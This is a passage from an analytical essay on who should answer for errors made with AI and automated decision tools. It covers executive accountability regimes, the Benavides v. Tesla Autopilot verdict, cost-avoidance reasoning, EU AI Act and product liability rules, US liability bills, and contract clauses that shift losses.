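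Evidence on whether the regime has improved how firms behave is weak. In the Prudential Regulation Authority's 2020 evaluation, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime was having a positive effect on individual behaviour. But these firms were answering their regulator, and Tetlock's experiments suggest that people shift towards what they think their audience wants to hear. The survey also had no comparison group. Fines under the regime have been rare, which could mean managers have become more careful or regulators find cases hard to prove. Nobody seems to have tested whether the regime changes how a bank's staff use automated advice.

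Tsetis (2026), in *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, argues for personal penalties for AI executives too. He says a fine on a large company is "just another line item", while its leaders can make billions from risks they impose on others. Tsetis co-founded a hair growth supplement company and has invested in the AI developers Anthropic and xAI. He says his own legal exposure made him look for dangers that no safety checklist covered and ensured that bad news reached him early. He would punish leaders who knowingly release dangerous systems, ignore or underfund their safety teams, or hide problems, but not those whose products merely fail.

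He is thinking mainly of developers, but most of his argument also applies to executives who deploy a tool. His evidence is his own experience, and a founder whose company succeeded may remember his legal worries more fondly than one whose company didn't. A penalty that depends on what an executive knew would also give her a reason to avoid finding out. The British test handles this better, because an executive who doesn't ask can be found not to have taken reasonable steps.

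### What an executive can be expected to know

An executive can answer for a system without seeing individual decisions. The head of a welfare agency will never open most of the files that its software handles, which is a good reason not to punish her for a single error. Vetrugno (2026) argues in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that a board doesn't need to understand every output of an algorithm as long as it has the means to control the system that produces it.

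An investigator could ask the executive how often staff overruled the tool, how many planted errors they caught, how long they had for each case and what she did when the answers were bad. She would have little excuse if she had never asked, but a much better one if she had asked and received false answers, unless there were warning signs. Robodebt shows why she shouldn't rely only on reports from people who want the project to succeed. An internal auditor who reports directly to her, or a sample of cases checked by outsiders, would be harder to manipulate.

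The named executive could also become a scapegoat. Technology was Abarca's job at TSB, and the regulators fined the bank £48.65 million as well over the failed migration, so he did not take all the blame. But the chief executive was not fined, and one might suspect that Abarca was blamed for a decision the whole board had made. The danger is greater if a firm simply names a middle manager as the owner of each tool, as it might if it followed the advice to pair every AI agent with a named person. She would be in the same position as Vasquez, the test driver whom Uber put alone in its car. A named owner should therefore have the power to change staffing, pause the tool and withdraw it. The organisation should also name her before anything goes wrong, so that it cannot wait and choose whoever it can most easily do without.

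Naming one person as responsible doesn't excuse everyone else. Withnell and Wilson deceived other people, and having a responsible minister above them would not have made that acceptable. Naming one person might even give others an excuse to keep quiet, because they could say the problem was that person's to deal with. Protecting staff who report problems would help counter this.

The strongest objection is that penalties may deter organisations from adopting useful tools. Suppose that a tool would reduce the number of wrong decisions staff make from 800 in 10,000 to 500. An executive who answers only for errors that involve the tool still has a good reason to reject it, because she could be blamed for the 500 errors made with it but not for the 800 made without it.

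Tsetis replies that accountability helped his company by making customers trust it. That may be true of a supplement that people choose to buy, but a benefits agency doesn't have to win its customers. A better answer is to judge the executive by the same standard whether or not she uses the tool. She should have to justify an 8% error rate just as she would a 5% one, and to explain why she turned down a tool that would have reduced it. The reasonable steps test also limits the deterrent, because an executive who tested and monitored the tool has a defence when it fails.

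Accountability takes up managers' time even when nobody is punished, because they have to document what they did. In 2025 the British government proposed changes intended to halve the burden that the Senior Managers Regime places on firms, without abolishing personal accountability. An organisation could reduce this work by naming an accountable executive only for tools that affect people's liberty, health or income, and it probably doesn't need one for a tool that sorts the office mail.

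## Should developers answer for users' over-reliance?

A tool's developer decides whether users see a bare answer or a score with an error rate, which option the software selects by default, and what the sales brochure promises. These choices influence how far people will rely on the tool even before they open a file. An executive who buys the tool can lighten her staff's caseloads, but she usually can't change what it shows them. A developer can also fix a bad screen for every customer at once, whereas an employer can retrain only its own staff.

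Small changes in presentation can have large effects. When Kentucky gave judges a recommendation alongside the risk prediction they already had, lenient decisions near the cut-off became much more common. Developers' promises probably matter too, since a lawyer who has bought a "hallucination-free" research tool sees less reason to look up the cases it cites. A user who must choose which recommendations to check needs to know how often the tool is wrong and in what sort of case, and often only the developer has enough test results to tell her.

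### Explanations can help and harm

One popular design remedy is to have the tool explain its answers, so that users can spot the bad ones. *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) reports an online experiment in which 200 people classified prices with an AI's help. Some saw which features had influenced each of the AI's answers. The researchers examined how often participants switched from a right answer to a wrong one from the AI.

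The explanations made the AI seem more transparent, which was directly associated with people giving up fewer correct answers. But people who found the AI more transparent also thought it more competent and assigned it more of the responsibility, and these attitudes were associated with giving up more. The researchers found no comparable effects when the AI was right, so the extra trust brought no matching benefit.

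This result doesn't prove that handing responsibility to an AI causes over-reliance. The researchers controlled who saw explanations but only measured trust and responsibility, and people who rely on an AI for other reasons may trust it more and assign it more responsibility. The result fits Skitka's finding that students who felt the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors. It also gives developers a good reason to test an explanation on users before selling it as a safeguard. As Matschak and colleagues point out, such explanations only approximate how the model reached its answer, so they can be misleading.

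### Airbus and Boeing

Design affects highly trained users too. On modern Airbus airliners, computers normally block commands that would take the aircraft outside safe limits, for example by raising the nose until it stalls. Boeing has traditionally let pilots override such limits. Kahn and colleagues compare the two companies and conclude that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among pilots. They favor neither approach. Each has its own risks, and each requires the manufacturer to apply it consistently and explain it clearly.

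Airbus pilots may come to rely on stall protection that isn't always available. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France Airbus over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, stall protection was lost, and one of the pilots kept pulling the nose up until the aircraft stalled. All 228 people on board died. Nobody can be sure that he was relying on the protection, but its loss had made pulling the nose up much more dangerous within seconds.

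Boeing departed from its own design philosophy with the 737 MAX. It added software that could repeatedly push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading, and left the software out of the pilots' manual. Faulty readings triggered it on two flights in 2018 and 2019, and 346 people died. These crews fought the automation, so they did not show automation bias. But the first crew probably didn't know the software existed, and holding them accountable would not have changed that. Kahn and colleagues recommend that manufacturers justify any departure from their usual design and make it clear to existing users.

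### Benavides v. Tesla

Car drivers get far less training than pilots. A Florida crash has become the best-known test of whether a developer must pay when a driver relies too much on automation. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home in his Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. Despite its name, Autopilot only assists the driver. It steers within a lane and keeps a safe distance from the car ahead, but the driver must keep watching the road.

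McGee was on the phone with an airline, trying to book a flight, when he dropped the phone and bent down to find it, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* (2025). The car went through a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Naibel Benavides Leon, a 22-year-old student, and her date, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. She died, and he was severely injured.

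McGee admitted that he had not been looking. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), issued shortly before the trial, he also conceded that if he had been watching, he would have had a clear view of the intersection for at least 1,000 feet, about 11 seconds at his speed. He conceded too that he had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's 45 mph limit on that road, and that about a minute before the crash a dashboard alert had warned him that the cruise control would not brake.

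McGee knew that stopping at stop signs was his job, not the car's, but he thought the car would stop for a parked vehicle. "I trusted the technology too much," he told the jury (Michigan Public, 2025). The car's sensors detected the stop sign, a pedestrian and the parked Tahoe, but it gave no audible warning and never applied its emergency brakes. The two sides disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had disabled those brakes.

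Angulo and Benavides's family settled separately with McGee for an undisclosed sum. They also sued Tesla, arguing that Autopilot's design was defective in three ways. Tesla let drivers use it on roads like this one, although the manual said its steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads. The car checked for hands on the wheel instead of using a camera to see whether the driver was paying attention, and it did not brake automatically for obstacles outside its lane. They said Tesla had also failed to warn drivers properly. Judge Beth Bloom let that claim go to trial partly because drivers might struggle to find the risks in a manual they had to read on the car's touchscreen (Stempel, 2025, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*).

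Perhaps the most damaging evidence was McGee's record of ignoring Autopilot's prompts to pay attention. If a driver ignored them repeatedly, Autopilot switched itself off, which Tesla called a "strikeout". The driver could restore it by shifting into park and back into drive. McGee had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car, including one on his last journey. Tesla recorded this misuse but did not significantly restrict his access to the system.

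A strikeout is a simple form of process accountability, because it penalises a driver for not paying attention whether or not he crashes. But McGee could undo the penalty in moments. A longer suspension would have penalised him more, and one of the plaintiffs' experts argued that it would have prevented the crash.

The marketing evidence was more mixed. Before McGee bought the car, Tesla had released a commercial saying that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". Two days before the crash, its chief executive, Elon Musk, said that human intervention would soon make driving less safe. There was no evidence that McGee had seen the commercial or heard Musk's statements, but he had probably watched online videos about the car's features, including one of people driving hands-free. Bloom dismissed a separate claim of misrepresentation.

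Other drivers may have misunderstood more. In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers (7%) thought the car could drive itself. If the same share of two million owners thought so, about 140,000 of them would be dangerously mistaken. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration later concluded that the name "Autopilot" was misleading and might lead drivers to trust the system too much.

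Tesla (2025) argued in a post-trial motion that McGee was the sole cause of the crash and that no car in the world in 2019 could have prevented it. Missy Cummings, an expert for the plaintiffs, had told jurors that other carmakers were already blocking their driver-assistance systems on unsuitable roads, according to Insurance Journal's *Tesla Failed to Stop Autopilot Misuse, Safety Expert Testifies* (2025). Both statements could be true. Cadillac's Super Cruise, on sale since 2017, worked only on mapped highways and used a camera to check where the driver was looking. It would have kept McGee from using hands-free steering on that road but would not have stopped a car while its driver pressed the accelerator.

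It is therefore uncertain whether better safeguards would have saved Benavides. McGee could have sped and dropped his phone in an ordinary car, as the plaintiffs' experts conceded, and other drivers have run the same stop sign without Autopilot. But a driver who has to steer has an immediate reason to watch the road, so a crash seems to me less likely without Autopilot, though nobody can say by how much.

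In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It put the plaintiffs' losses at about $129 million, so Tesla's share was $42.6 million, with $19.5 million going to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo. It also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish rather than compensate. Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026 and said the evidence "more than supported" it, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

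Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) still listed the case as pending in August, and the court appears not to have ruled by early December. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that three states have asked the court to overturn the judgment, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the losses. That limit would cut Tesla's total bill from about $243 million to about $170 million.

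The punitive award is the part of the damages most likely to shrink. In 2025 a Florida appeals court refused to allow punitive damages in *Tesla v. Banner*, another Autopilot case, because the system met industry standards and Tesla had repeatedly warned against misuse. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) adds that the jury held the driver primarily responsible. That argument is weaker because whether Tesla deserves punishment depends on its own conduct, not the driver's.

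One verdict doesn't settle how other juries will decide. In the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared Tesla. Benavides was the first bystander among the victims in these trials, and she had never agreed to rely on the system. Other claims end without any public finding of fault. Tesla settled another in September 2026, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026). McGee had no employer between him and the developer, so the Benavides case gives little guidance on dividing responsibility between, say, a software company and a hospital.

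### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

Calabresi's principle offers a way to make that division by placing losses on the party that can avoid them most cheaply, which he called the "cheapest cost avoider".

In an example with invented figures, a diagnostic tool used in 1,000 hospitals causes $20 million of harm a year because doctors accept its wrong advice. The developer could halve the harm by redesigning the screen for $2 million a year. The hospitals could have a second doctor review each case, which would cost $10 million a year in total and prevent 60% of whatever harm remained.

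The redesign is worth doing, since it prevents $10 million of harm for $2 million. After it, the review would cost $10 million and prevent $6 million of harm, which is 60% of the remaining $10 million, so it would not be worth adding. It would be worth adding if it cost only $3 million. The table shows the combined annual cost of precautions and remaining harm, in millions of dollars.

| Precautions | Remaining harm | Total cost if the review costs 10 | Total cost if the review costs 3 |
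|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Redesign only | 10 | 12 | 12 |
| Review only | 8 | 18 | 11 |
| Both | 4 | 16 | 9 |

With the expensive review, putting the whole loss on the developer makes sense because it is the cheapest cost avoider. With the cheap review, putting the whole loss on one party can fail. If only the developer is liable, it redesigns the screen, but the hospitals skip the $3 million review, and the total cost is $12 million. If only the hospitals are liable, they pay for the review, but the developer has no reason to redesign the screen, and the total is $11 million. The lowest total, $9 million, requires both the redesign and the review.

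In theory, the hospitals and the developer could agree on the redesign by bargaining. Once the hospitals review every case, the redesign prevents another $4 million of harm, or $4,000 per hospital, and costs the developer $2,000 per hospital. Hospitals that are liable should therefore be willing to pay $3,000 more for the safer version. But each hospital sees too few errors of its own to tell whether that version is safer, and a competitor could promise the same improvement without making it.

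Dividing every loss in fixed shares doesn't necessarily help either. Suppose the developer always pays a third. If the hospitals are already reviewing cases, the redesign saves the developer a third of $4 million, or about $1.3 million, which is less than the redesign costs.

A better rule would make each party liable for skipping a precaution that was worth taking. A developer that failed to redesign while the hospitals did their reviews would owe the whole $8 million of remaining harm, so it would rather spend $2 million on the redesign. Hospitals that skipped the review after a redesign would owe $10 million, so they would rather spend $3 million on the review. The Benavides verdict is closer to this rule than to a fixed share, because Tesla owed its third only after the jury had found fault with its product.

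This approach has two drawbacks. Courts have to estimate what each precaution would have cost and prevented, which is much harder than reading it from a table. And if everyone takes proper care, patients bear the last $4 million of harm unless insurance or a compensation fund covers it.

McGee could easily have looked up, which is a good reason to hold him at fault for the Key Largo crash and might seem to make him the cheapest cost avoider. But drivers already risk death, prosecution and lawsuits by looking away from the road, and some still do it, so adding to their liability may not prevent many more crashes. A software update can reach every driver. In December 2023, Tesla recalled two million cars and updated their software over the internet to make alerts more prominent and eventually suspend drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Cummings thought this remedy would probably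 have suspended McGee before the crash. The remedy's overall effect is unclear, though. The regulator counted 20 crashes after the recall and opened a new investigation into whether it had been adequate.

### Warnings and innovation

Tesla's supporters say that the company did enough by warning drivers. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which three other industry groups joined, argues that nobody needs a warning that it is dangerous to run a stop sign while looking for a phone. That danger is obvious, but it is not obvious what the car will do about a parked SUV while the driver is pressing the accelerator, and McGee was wrong about what it would do.

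The brief also argues that requiring more warnings would lead people to ignore them all. This is plausible, but it is a reason to change the design. A driver who ignores a manual's warning about unsuitable roads still can't use a system that won't switch on there. Even drivers who thoroughly understand a system's limits may rely on it too much. Kahn and colleagues quote an email that Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, wrote in 2016 after testing Autopilot. He had become so comfortable that he drove past exits while "immersed in emails or calls", and he admitted in the same message that this was not a recommended use.

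The Chamber's most serious objection is that the verdict amounts to an "innovation tax". The plaintiffs claimed that a car with Autopilot needed the three missing safeguards, but not that every car did. Tesla might therefore have reduced its risk of being sued by leaving out driver assistance, even if the technology prevents more crashes than it causes. Lawsuits arise only from crashes that happen, so a developer could pay for the harm its product does without being fully rewarded for the harm it prevents.

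The best reply is to hold developers liable only if they skipped a precaution that was worth its cost. A carmaker that added driver assistance with reasonable safeguards would then owe nothing for a crash the safeguards failed to prevent, and would have no reason to remove the feature. Jurors should judge the developer by what was reasonable at the time, as Florida law already requires. The Chamber fears that they will use hindsight anyway, which is a fair worry when a trial is held six years after a crash. But that worry doesn't settle this case, because the NTSB had already recommended precautions after a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016. It told Tesla and five other carmakers to restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for and to get better at detecting inattentive drivers. Tesla did not respond.

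### Uses that nobody foresaw

An autopilot does one job, but people use a general-purpose chatbot for many, and its developer can't foresee them all. It would therefore be unfair to hold the developer responsible for every result.

Product law doesn't usually go that far. Under one of Florida's tests, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way. After the Avianca case in 2023, every chatbot developer could foresee that some lawyers would file invented citations unchecked, even if none could predict each brief. Developers could link each citation to its case or show a plain notice that the system had not found the case in any database. If a hospital used the chatbot to set drug doses, against the developer's clear instructions, the hospital would be better placed to prevent the harm.

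A company that runs its model on its own servers can also learn how people use it, much as Tesla could see McGee's strikeouts. This makes more misuse foreseeable over time. A drawback is that a developer required to look for over-reliance has a reason to read its customers' conversations.

### Would users become careless?

If developers pay for the harm, users may take less care. Economists call this moral hazard, and the experiment on explanations gives some reason to take it seriously, since people who held the AI more responsible also followed more of its wrong advice. But people can hold an AI responsible without expecting its developer to pay. Dharanikota and Ilango have begun a trial of forecasting advice that may give better evidence, because they will tell some participants that an outside team is responsible for the tool's errors.

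Shared fault is the usual answer to the concern that holding developers liable will make users careless. The jury assigned McGee two-thirds of the blame, and Tesla's liability did not reduce his share. Whoever pays the damages, users can also lose their professional licences or, if they are driving, their lives. Moral hazard affects developers too, because a developer that expects users to take all the blame has less reason to make its product safe.

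Shared fault can leave victims without full compensation, though. McGee's share of the losses in the Benavides case was about $86 million, far more than most drivers could pay. Making the developer cover whatever the user can't would protect victims better, but Tesla would then have owed up to three times its own share, depending on how much McGee could pay. Compulsory insurance for users would spread that cost more fairly, and insurers could charge careless users more.

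### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish the weights of their models, the numbers that determine how a model responds. Anyone can then download the model, alter it and build it into a product. The original developer can't see who is using it, add a warning to other people's products or withdraw a faulty version, as Tesla could with its software. It may also earn nothing from the copies, so heavy liability could lead it to stop publishing models that many people find useful.

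Each party should answer for what it controlled. The original developer can test the model before release, publish honest error rates and say which uses it has not tested. If it advertises the model as reliable enough to read X-rays without a doctor, it should answer for that claim. A company that later turns the model into a medical product chooses the interface, the defaults and the marketing, so it should take on a developer's duties for those choices. The original developer's loss of control after release is a reason to limit its liability for what others do later, but also a reason for it to take more care beforehand, because it may not be able to recall the model.

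Victims can still go uncompensated if the company that adapted the model has no money or can't be found. Making the original developer pay instead would compensate more victims, but it would also punish the developer for things it couldn't prevent. The case for this is strongest where the harm was easy to foresee and the developer could have reduced it before release.

### Aren't professionals trained to judge?

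Developers of medical and legal tools can say that their customers are experts whose job is to evaluate advice. Similarly, under the learned intermediary doctrine in American drug law, a manufacturer can usually meet its duty to warn by informing the doctor instead of each patient. A radiologist surely has a greater duty to question software than a driver who learned about it from an online video.

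But the doctrine protects a drug company only if it has given the doctor an adequate warning. A developer that hides or exaggerates its tool's accuracy deprives the professional of information she needs to use her training. Expertise also doesn't fully protect against over-reliance. In a study by Bernstein and colleagues, radiologists missed many more cancers when an AI wrongly classified images as normal.

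The developer's choices still matter. The same radiologists missed fewer cancers when the AI also drew a box around suspicious areas, although practice may explain some of the difference. If further tests confirmed that the box helped, a developer that left it out to save money would have little justification for blaming the radiologist alone.

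## How do laws and bills divide responsibility?

Whether a developer is liable for leaving out a useful safeguard depends partly on where the harm occurs. The European Union has passed laws that give duties to both developers and the organisations that deploy their systems, although the most relevant ones don't apply yet. The United States has no federal law that divides responsibility for AI errors, so state law on negligence and defective products applies instead. Members of Congress have proposed shifting responsibility in opposite directions.

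### Duties under the EU AI Act

Most of the AI Act's requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many tools for hiring, credit scoring, public benefits and policing, and many medical devices. The Act calls the developer of a system the "provider" and the organisation that uses it the "deployer".

Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, which the article names as a particular concern with systems that give recommendations.

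Awareness alone may not achieve much, since teaching the students in Skitka's study about the two kinds of error did not reduce their omission errors. A provider might try to satisfy the awareness part of Article 14 with a paragraph in the manual. The broader duty to make oversight effective is more promising because a regulator could test compliance by planting errors.

Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An agency whose caseworkers need a manager's permission to depart from a score would struggle to show that the caseworkers have the necessary authority. The article doesn't mention time, but a caseworker with two minutes per file could reasonably say that she lacks support. The Act gives her no duty of her own, because her employer is the deployer.

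Another rule covers software that identifies people from a distance, like the system in the Reno casino. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. A second crew member did not help in Skitka's simulator, so the rule's value probably depends on how separate the two checks are. EU or national lawmakers can exempt police and border authorities if they consider the requirement disproportionate, so a casino guard could need a second check when a police officer does not.

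A deployer can take on the provider's duties by changing what a system is for. For example, a hospital that turned a general chatbot into a tool for setting drug doses might take on those duties.

The duties in Articles 14 and 26 were due to start on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Authorities will then be able to fine companies up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but none of this money goes to people harmed by wrong decisions. Each country decides whether its public bodies can be fined.

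The EU has begun enforcing its rules for developers of general-purpose models, which power most chatbots, but these rules don't compensate victims either. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, told Jahangir (2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*) that the EU's AI Office gained its powers over these developers on 2 August. About three weeks later, the European Commission began asking companies how they were complying.

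### Compensation under the Product Liability Directive

An injured person can seek compensation under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, and member states have until that day to write it into national law. A tool that a hospital installed last year stays under the 1985 rules, which do not clearly cover software. A substantial update could make the tool count as a new product, which the new directive would cover.

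The revised directive treats software as a product and its developer as the manufacturer. Liability is strict, so the claimant doesn't have to show that the developer was careless. If the developer is outside the EU, the claimant can usually sue the importer or the developer's representative in the EU instead. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside any commercial activity, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for defects in that product.

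Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of harm: death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological injury, damage to property that they don't use solely for work, and loss of personal data files. Someone whom an algorithm wrongly flagged for benefit fraud could not recover the lost money this way, and neither could the Munich publisher that Google's summary linked to a scam. They would have to rely on other laws, so the directive does little for the victims of many errors officials make with automated advice.

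The claimant must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered harm and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts consider how the developer presented the product and how people could be expected to use it. A patient could therefore argue that a product is defective if its screen encourages doctors to accept wrong advice.

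She will rarely have the technical evidence to prove this. Once she has presented a plausible case, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must presume that the product was defective if any of the following is true:

- The developer fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- The product obviously malfunctioned during ordinary or foreseeable use.

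If the technology is so complex that an injured person would still find it excessively difficult to prove a defect or its link to her injury, she needs to show only that the defect or link is likely. The court must then presume that it exists. In every case, the developer can try to rebut the presumption.

The presumption about safety rules could make Article 14 of the AI Act much more useful to patients, because they could establish a defect by showing that a developer breached its duty to design for effective oversight. But the directive takes effect nearly 20 months before Article 14 applies to medical devices, so patients won't be able to make that argument at first.

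Under the directive, the developer of a defective product owes an injured person full compensation even if a careless user contributed to the harm, although national law may let the developer recover some of it from the user. A manufacturer in Tesla's position in the Benavides case would therefore owe a bystander all of the compensation, not just a third, and would bear the risk that the driver couldn't repay his part. An injured driver could receive less, or nothing, because of his own carelessness.

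In 2022 the Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims, including those against organisations that deploy AI. It would have helped claimants obtain evidence about high-risk systems, and in some cases let courts presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

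Several members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, now say recent incidents with AI agents have exposed gaps in the law, according to Uuk. Jahangir reports that Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's technology chief, has repeatedly said the AI Act is enough to deal with the risks from such agents.

Reviving the 2022 text would do little about automation bias. Its preamble excluded cases in which an AI system only gave advice and a person then acted on it, on the grounds that the harm could be traced to the person. That exclusion would cover a doctor who follows a wrong recommendation.

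### Two opposite American bills

American courts can hold AI developers liable under existing law. In *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a court allowed a product liability claim over a chatbot that had allegedly contributed to a teenager's death, as UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* explains. Another court let job applicants pursue discrimination claims against the software company Workday, on the theory that its screening tool had acted as an agent of the employers who used it. Both rulings allowed the claims to continue without deciding who was at fault.

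None of the federal proposals described here is law. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then will lapse unless its sponsors introduce it again.

The *RISE Act of 2025*, a bill Republican Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in the U.S. Congress that June, would protect AI developers whose customers are professionals. In *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), Lummis says doctors, lawyers, engineers and financial advisers would still have a legal duty to verify the AI's outputs and stand behind their advice.

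The bill, *S. 2081*, would protect a developer from lawsuits over errors its product makes while a professional is using it to serve a client, unless the developer was reckless or committed willful misconduct. To qualify, the developer would have to publish a "model card" that describes the product's training data, test results, intended uses and limitations. It would also have to publish a specification of the model, from which it could remove only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and give professionals clear documentation of the product's known limitations and the ways it fails.

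The developer has 30 days to update these documents after it releases a new version or discovers a serious new way the product fails. If missing the deadline causes harm, the developer loses its immunity.

The bill would give users information they often lack. A radiologist who knows that a tool does badly on children's scans can check those scans more carefully. But disclosure helps only if she reads the documents and remembers them when she examines a scan. Disclosing a weakness also gives the developer less legal reason to fix it. The developer could accurately document a misleading screen and leave it unchanged, at least if doing so isn't reckless.

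AIP's science policy tracker lists no cosponsors for the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025 and no action since its introduction.

The *AI LEAD Act* (2025) would put most of the burden on developers instead. The Democrat Dick Durbin and the Republican Josh Hawley introduced it in September 2025, and the Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee. It would let people sue a developer in federal court on four grounds:

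- The developer was careless in designing the product.
- It was careless about instructions or warnings.
- The product did not live up to a specific promise.
- The product was defective and unreasonably dangerous, even if the developer took every possible care.

The fourth ground covers foreseeable misuse of a product, which should include accepting a tool's advice without checking it. A claimant who argues that the design was careless must usually show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. A developer need not warn about dangers that are obvious to an ordinary user. The bill counts financial and reputational injury as harm, so it would cover a false accusation of fraud, which the EU directive leaves out.

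Under the bill, a deploying organisation would be liable only if it substantially modified the product or intentionally misused it. This would protect a hospital that installs a tool as intended, even if it gives its doctors far too little time to check the tool. The hospital has neither altered the product nor used it for the wrong purpose, so its managers would face no claim under the bill for the conditions that made over-reliance likely. They might still be liable under existing state law, because the bill overrides state law only where the two conflict.

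The deploying organisation would also have to cover the liability of a developer that is bankrupt or beyond the court's reach. This protects victims and gives hospitals a reason to avoid suppliers that might disappear. But a hospital that chose its supplier carefully could still have to pay for harm caused by a design it had no power to change.

If both parties contributed to the harm, the bill would make each "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm" it caused. This wording is confusing because joint and several liability normally lets a victim collect the whole loss from either party. Congress would need to clarify whether each party could be liable for the whole loss or only for its own portion.

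### Drafts about AI agents, and a Californian law

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October 2026. The proposal concerns harm that AI systems do by acting on their own. It would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm done by their AI agents, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Trahan's announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, calls the text a discussion draft, so she was inviting comments before introducing it as a bill.

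The SAFE AI Act, also a discussion draft, has two Democratic sponsors, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and one Republican, Celeste Maloy. It would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). It would also create federal safety standards for the most advanced models. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. According to Jacobs' announcement of the outline (2026), the bill would impose civil penalties for violations and leave states free to adopt stronger protections.

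An AI agent that breaks into a company's computers has clearly acted against a third party. It is less clear that a tool has done so when a doctor decides to follow its wrong advice. Unless the final texts define "action" broadly, these proposals may help victims of autonomous agents much more than victims of automation bias.

The Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn, would spread responsibility more widely than the AI LEAD Act. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), it would require both developers and deploying organisations to take care to prevent foreseeable harm. It might therefore cover a hospital that gives its doctors too little time, whereas the AI LEAD Act would not.

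California has already passed a narrower law, AB 316. Since 1 January 2026, it has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm by itself (PYMNTS, *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?*, 2026). Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements would fail there. But the law sets no rule for dividing a loss among the remaining parties. A developer and a hospital can still dispute whether the hospital misused the product or the developer designed it badly.

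### Contracts that move the loss

A contract can change who finally pays, whatever share the law assigns to each party. The two most important kinds of clause are liability caps, which limit how much the developer owes its customer, and indemnities, which go further by requiring the customer to reimburse the developer for claims that other people bring.

In an invented example, a patient suffers $1 million of harm. A court finds the developer 70% responsible and the hospital 30%, and allows the patient to collect the whole sum from either. The hospital pays the developer $50,000 a year for the tool.

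| Contract between hospital and developer | Developer finally pays | Hospital finally pays |
|---|---|---|
| No relevant clause | $700,000 | $300,000 |
| Developer's liability to the hospital capped at one year's fee, and the patient collects from the hospital | $50,000 | $950,000 |
| Hospital indemnifies the developer for all claims | $0 | $1,000,000 |

The patient receives the same amount in every row, as long as somebody can pay. But the clauses remove most or all of the developer's financial reason to improve the tool, even though the court found the developer mainly responsible.

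Such contracts "do not bind consumers or regulators", according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, whose analysis PYMNTS reports. A patient who never signed the contract can still sue the developer. The EU directive likewise prevents a developer from using a contract to limit what it owes an injured person, but it leaves businesses considerable freedom to divide the cost among themselves.

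The AI LEAD Act would make it unlawful for a developer to "unreasonably" limit liability in a contract with a deploying organisation. This would probably rule out the cap in the example. The indemnity is harder to classify, because the developer could argue that it remains fully liable to the patient and has only arranged for someone else to pay.

The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, has proposed two model bills for state legislatures that would close this loophole for frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models. One would void business contracts that shift a frontier developer's liability onto others (Future of Life Institute, 2026). A companion bill would specifically void contracts that force others to indemnify such a developer (Future of Life Institute, 2026). A company that makes only a specialised diagnostic tool may fall outside both bills.

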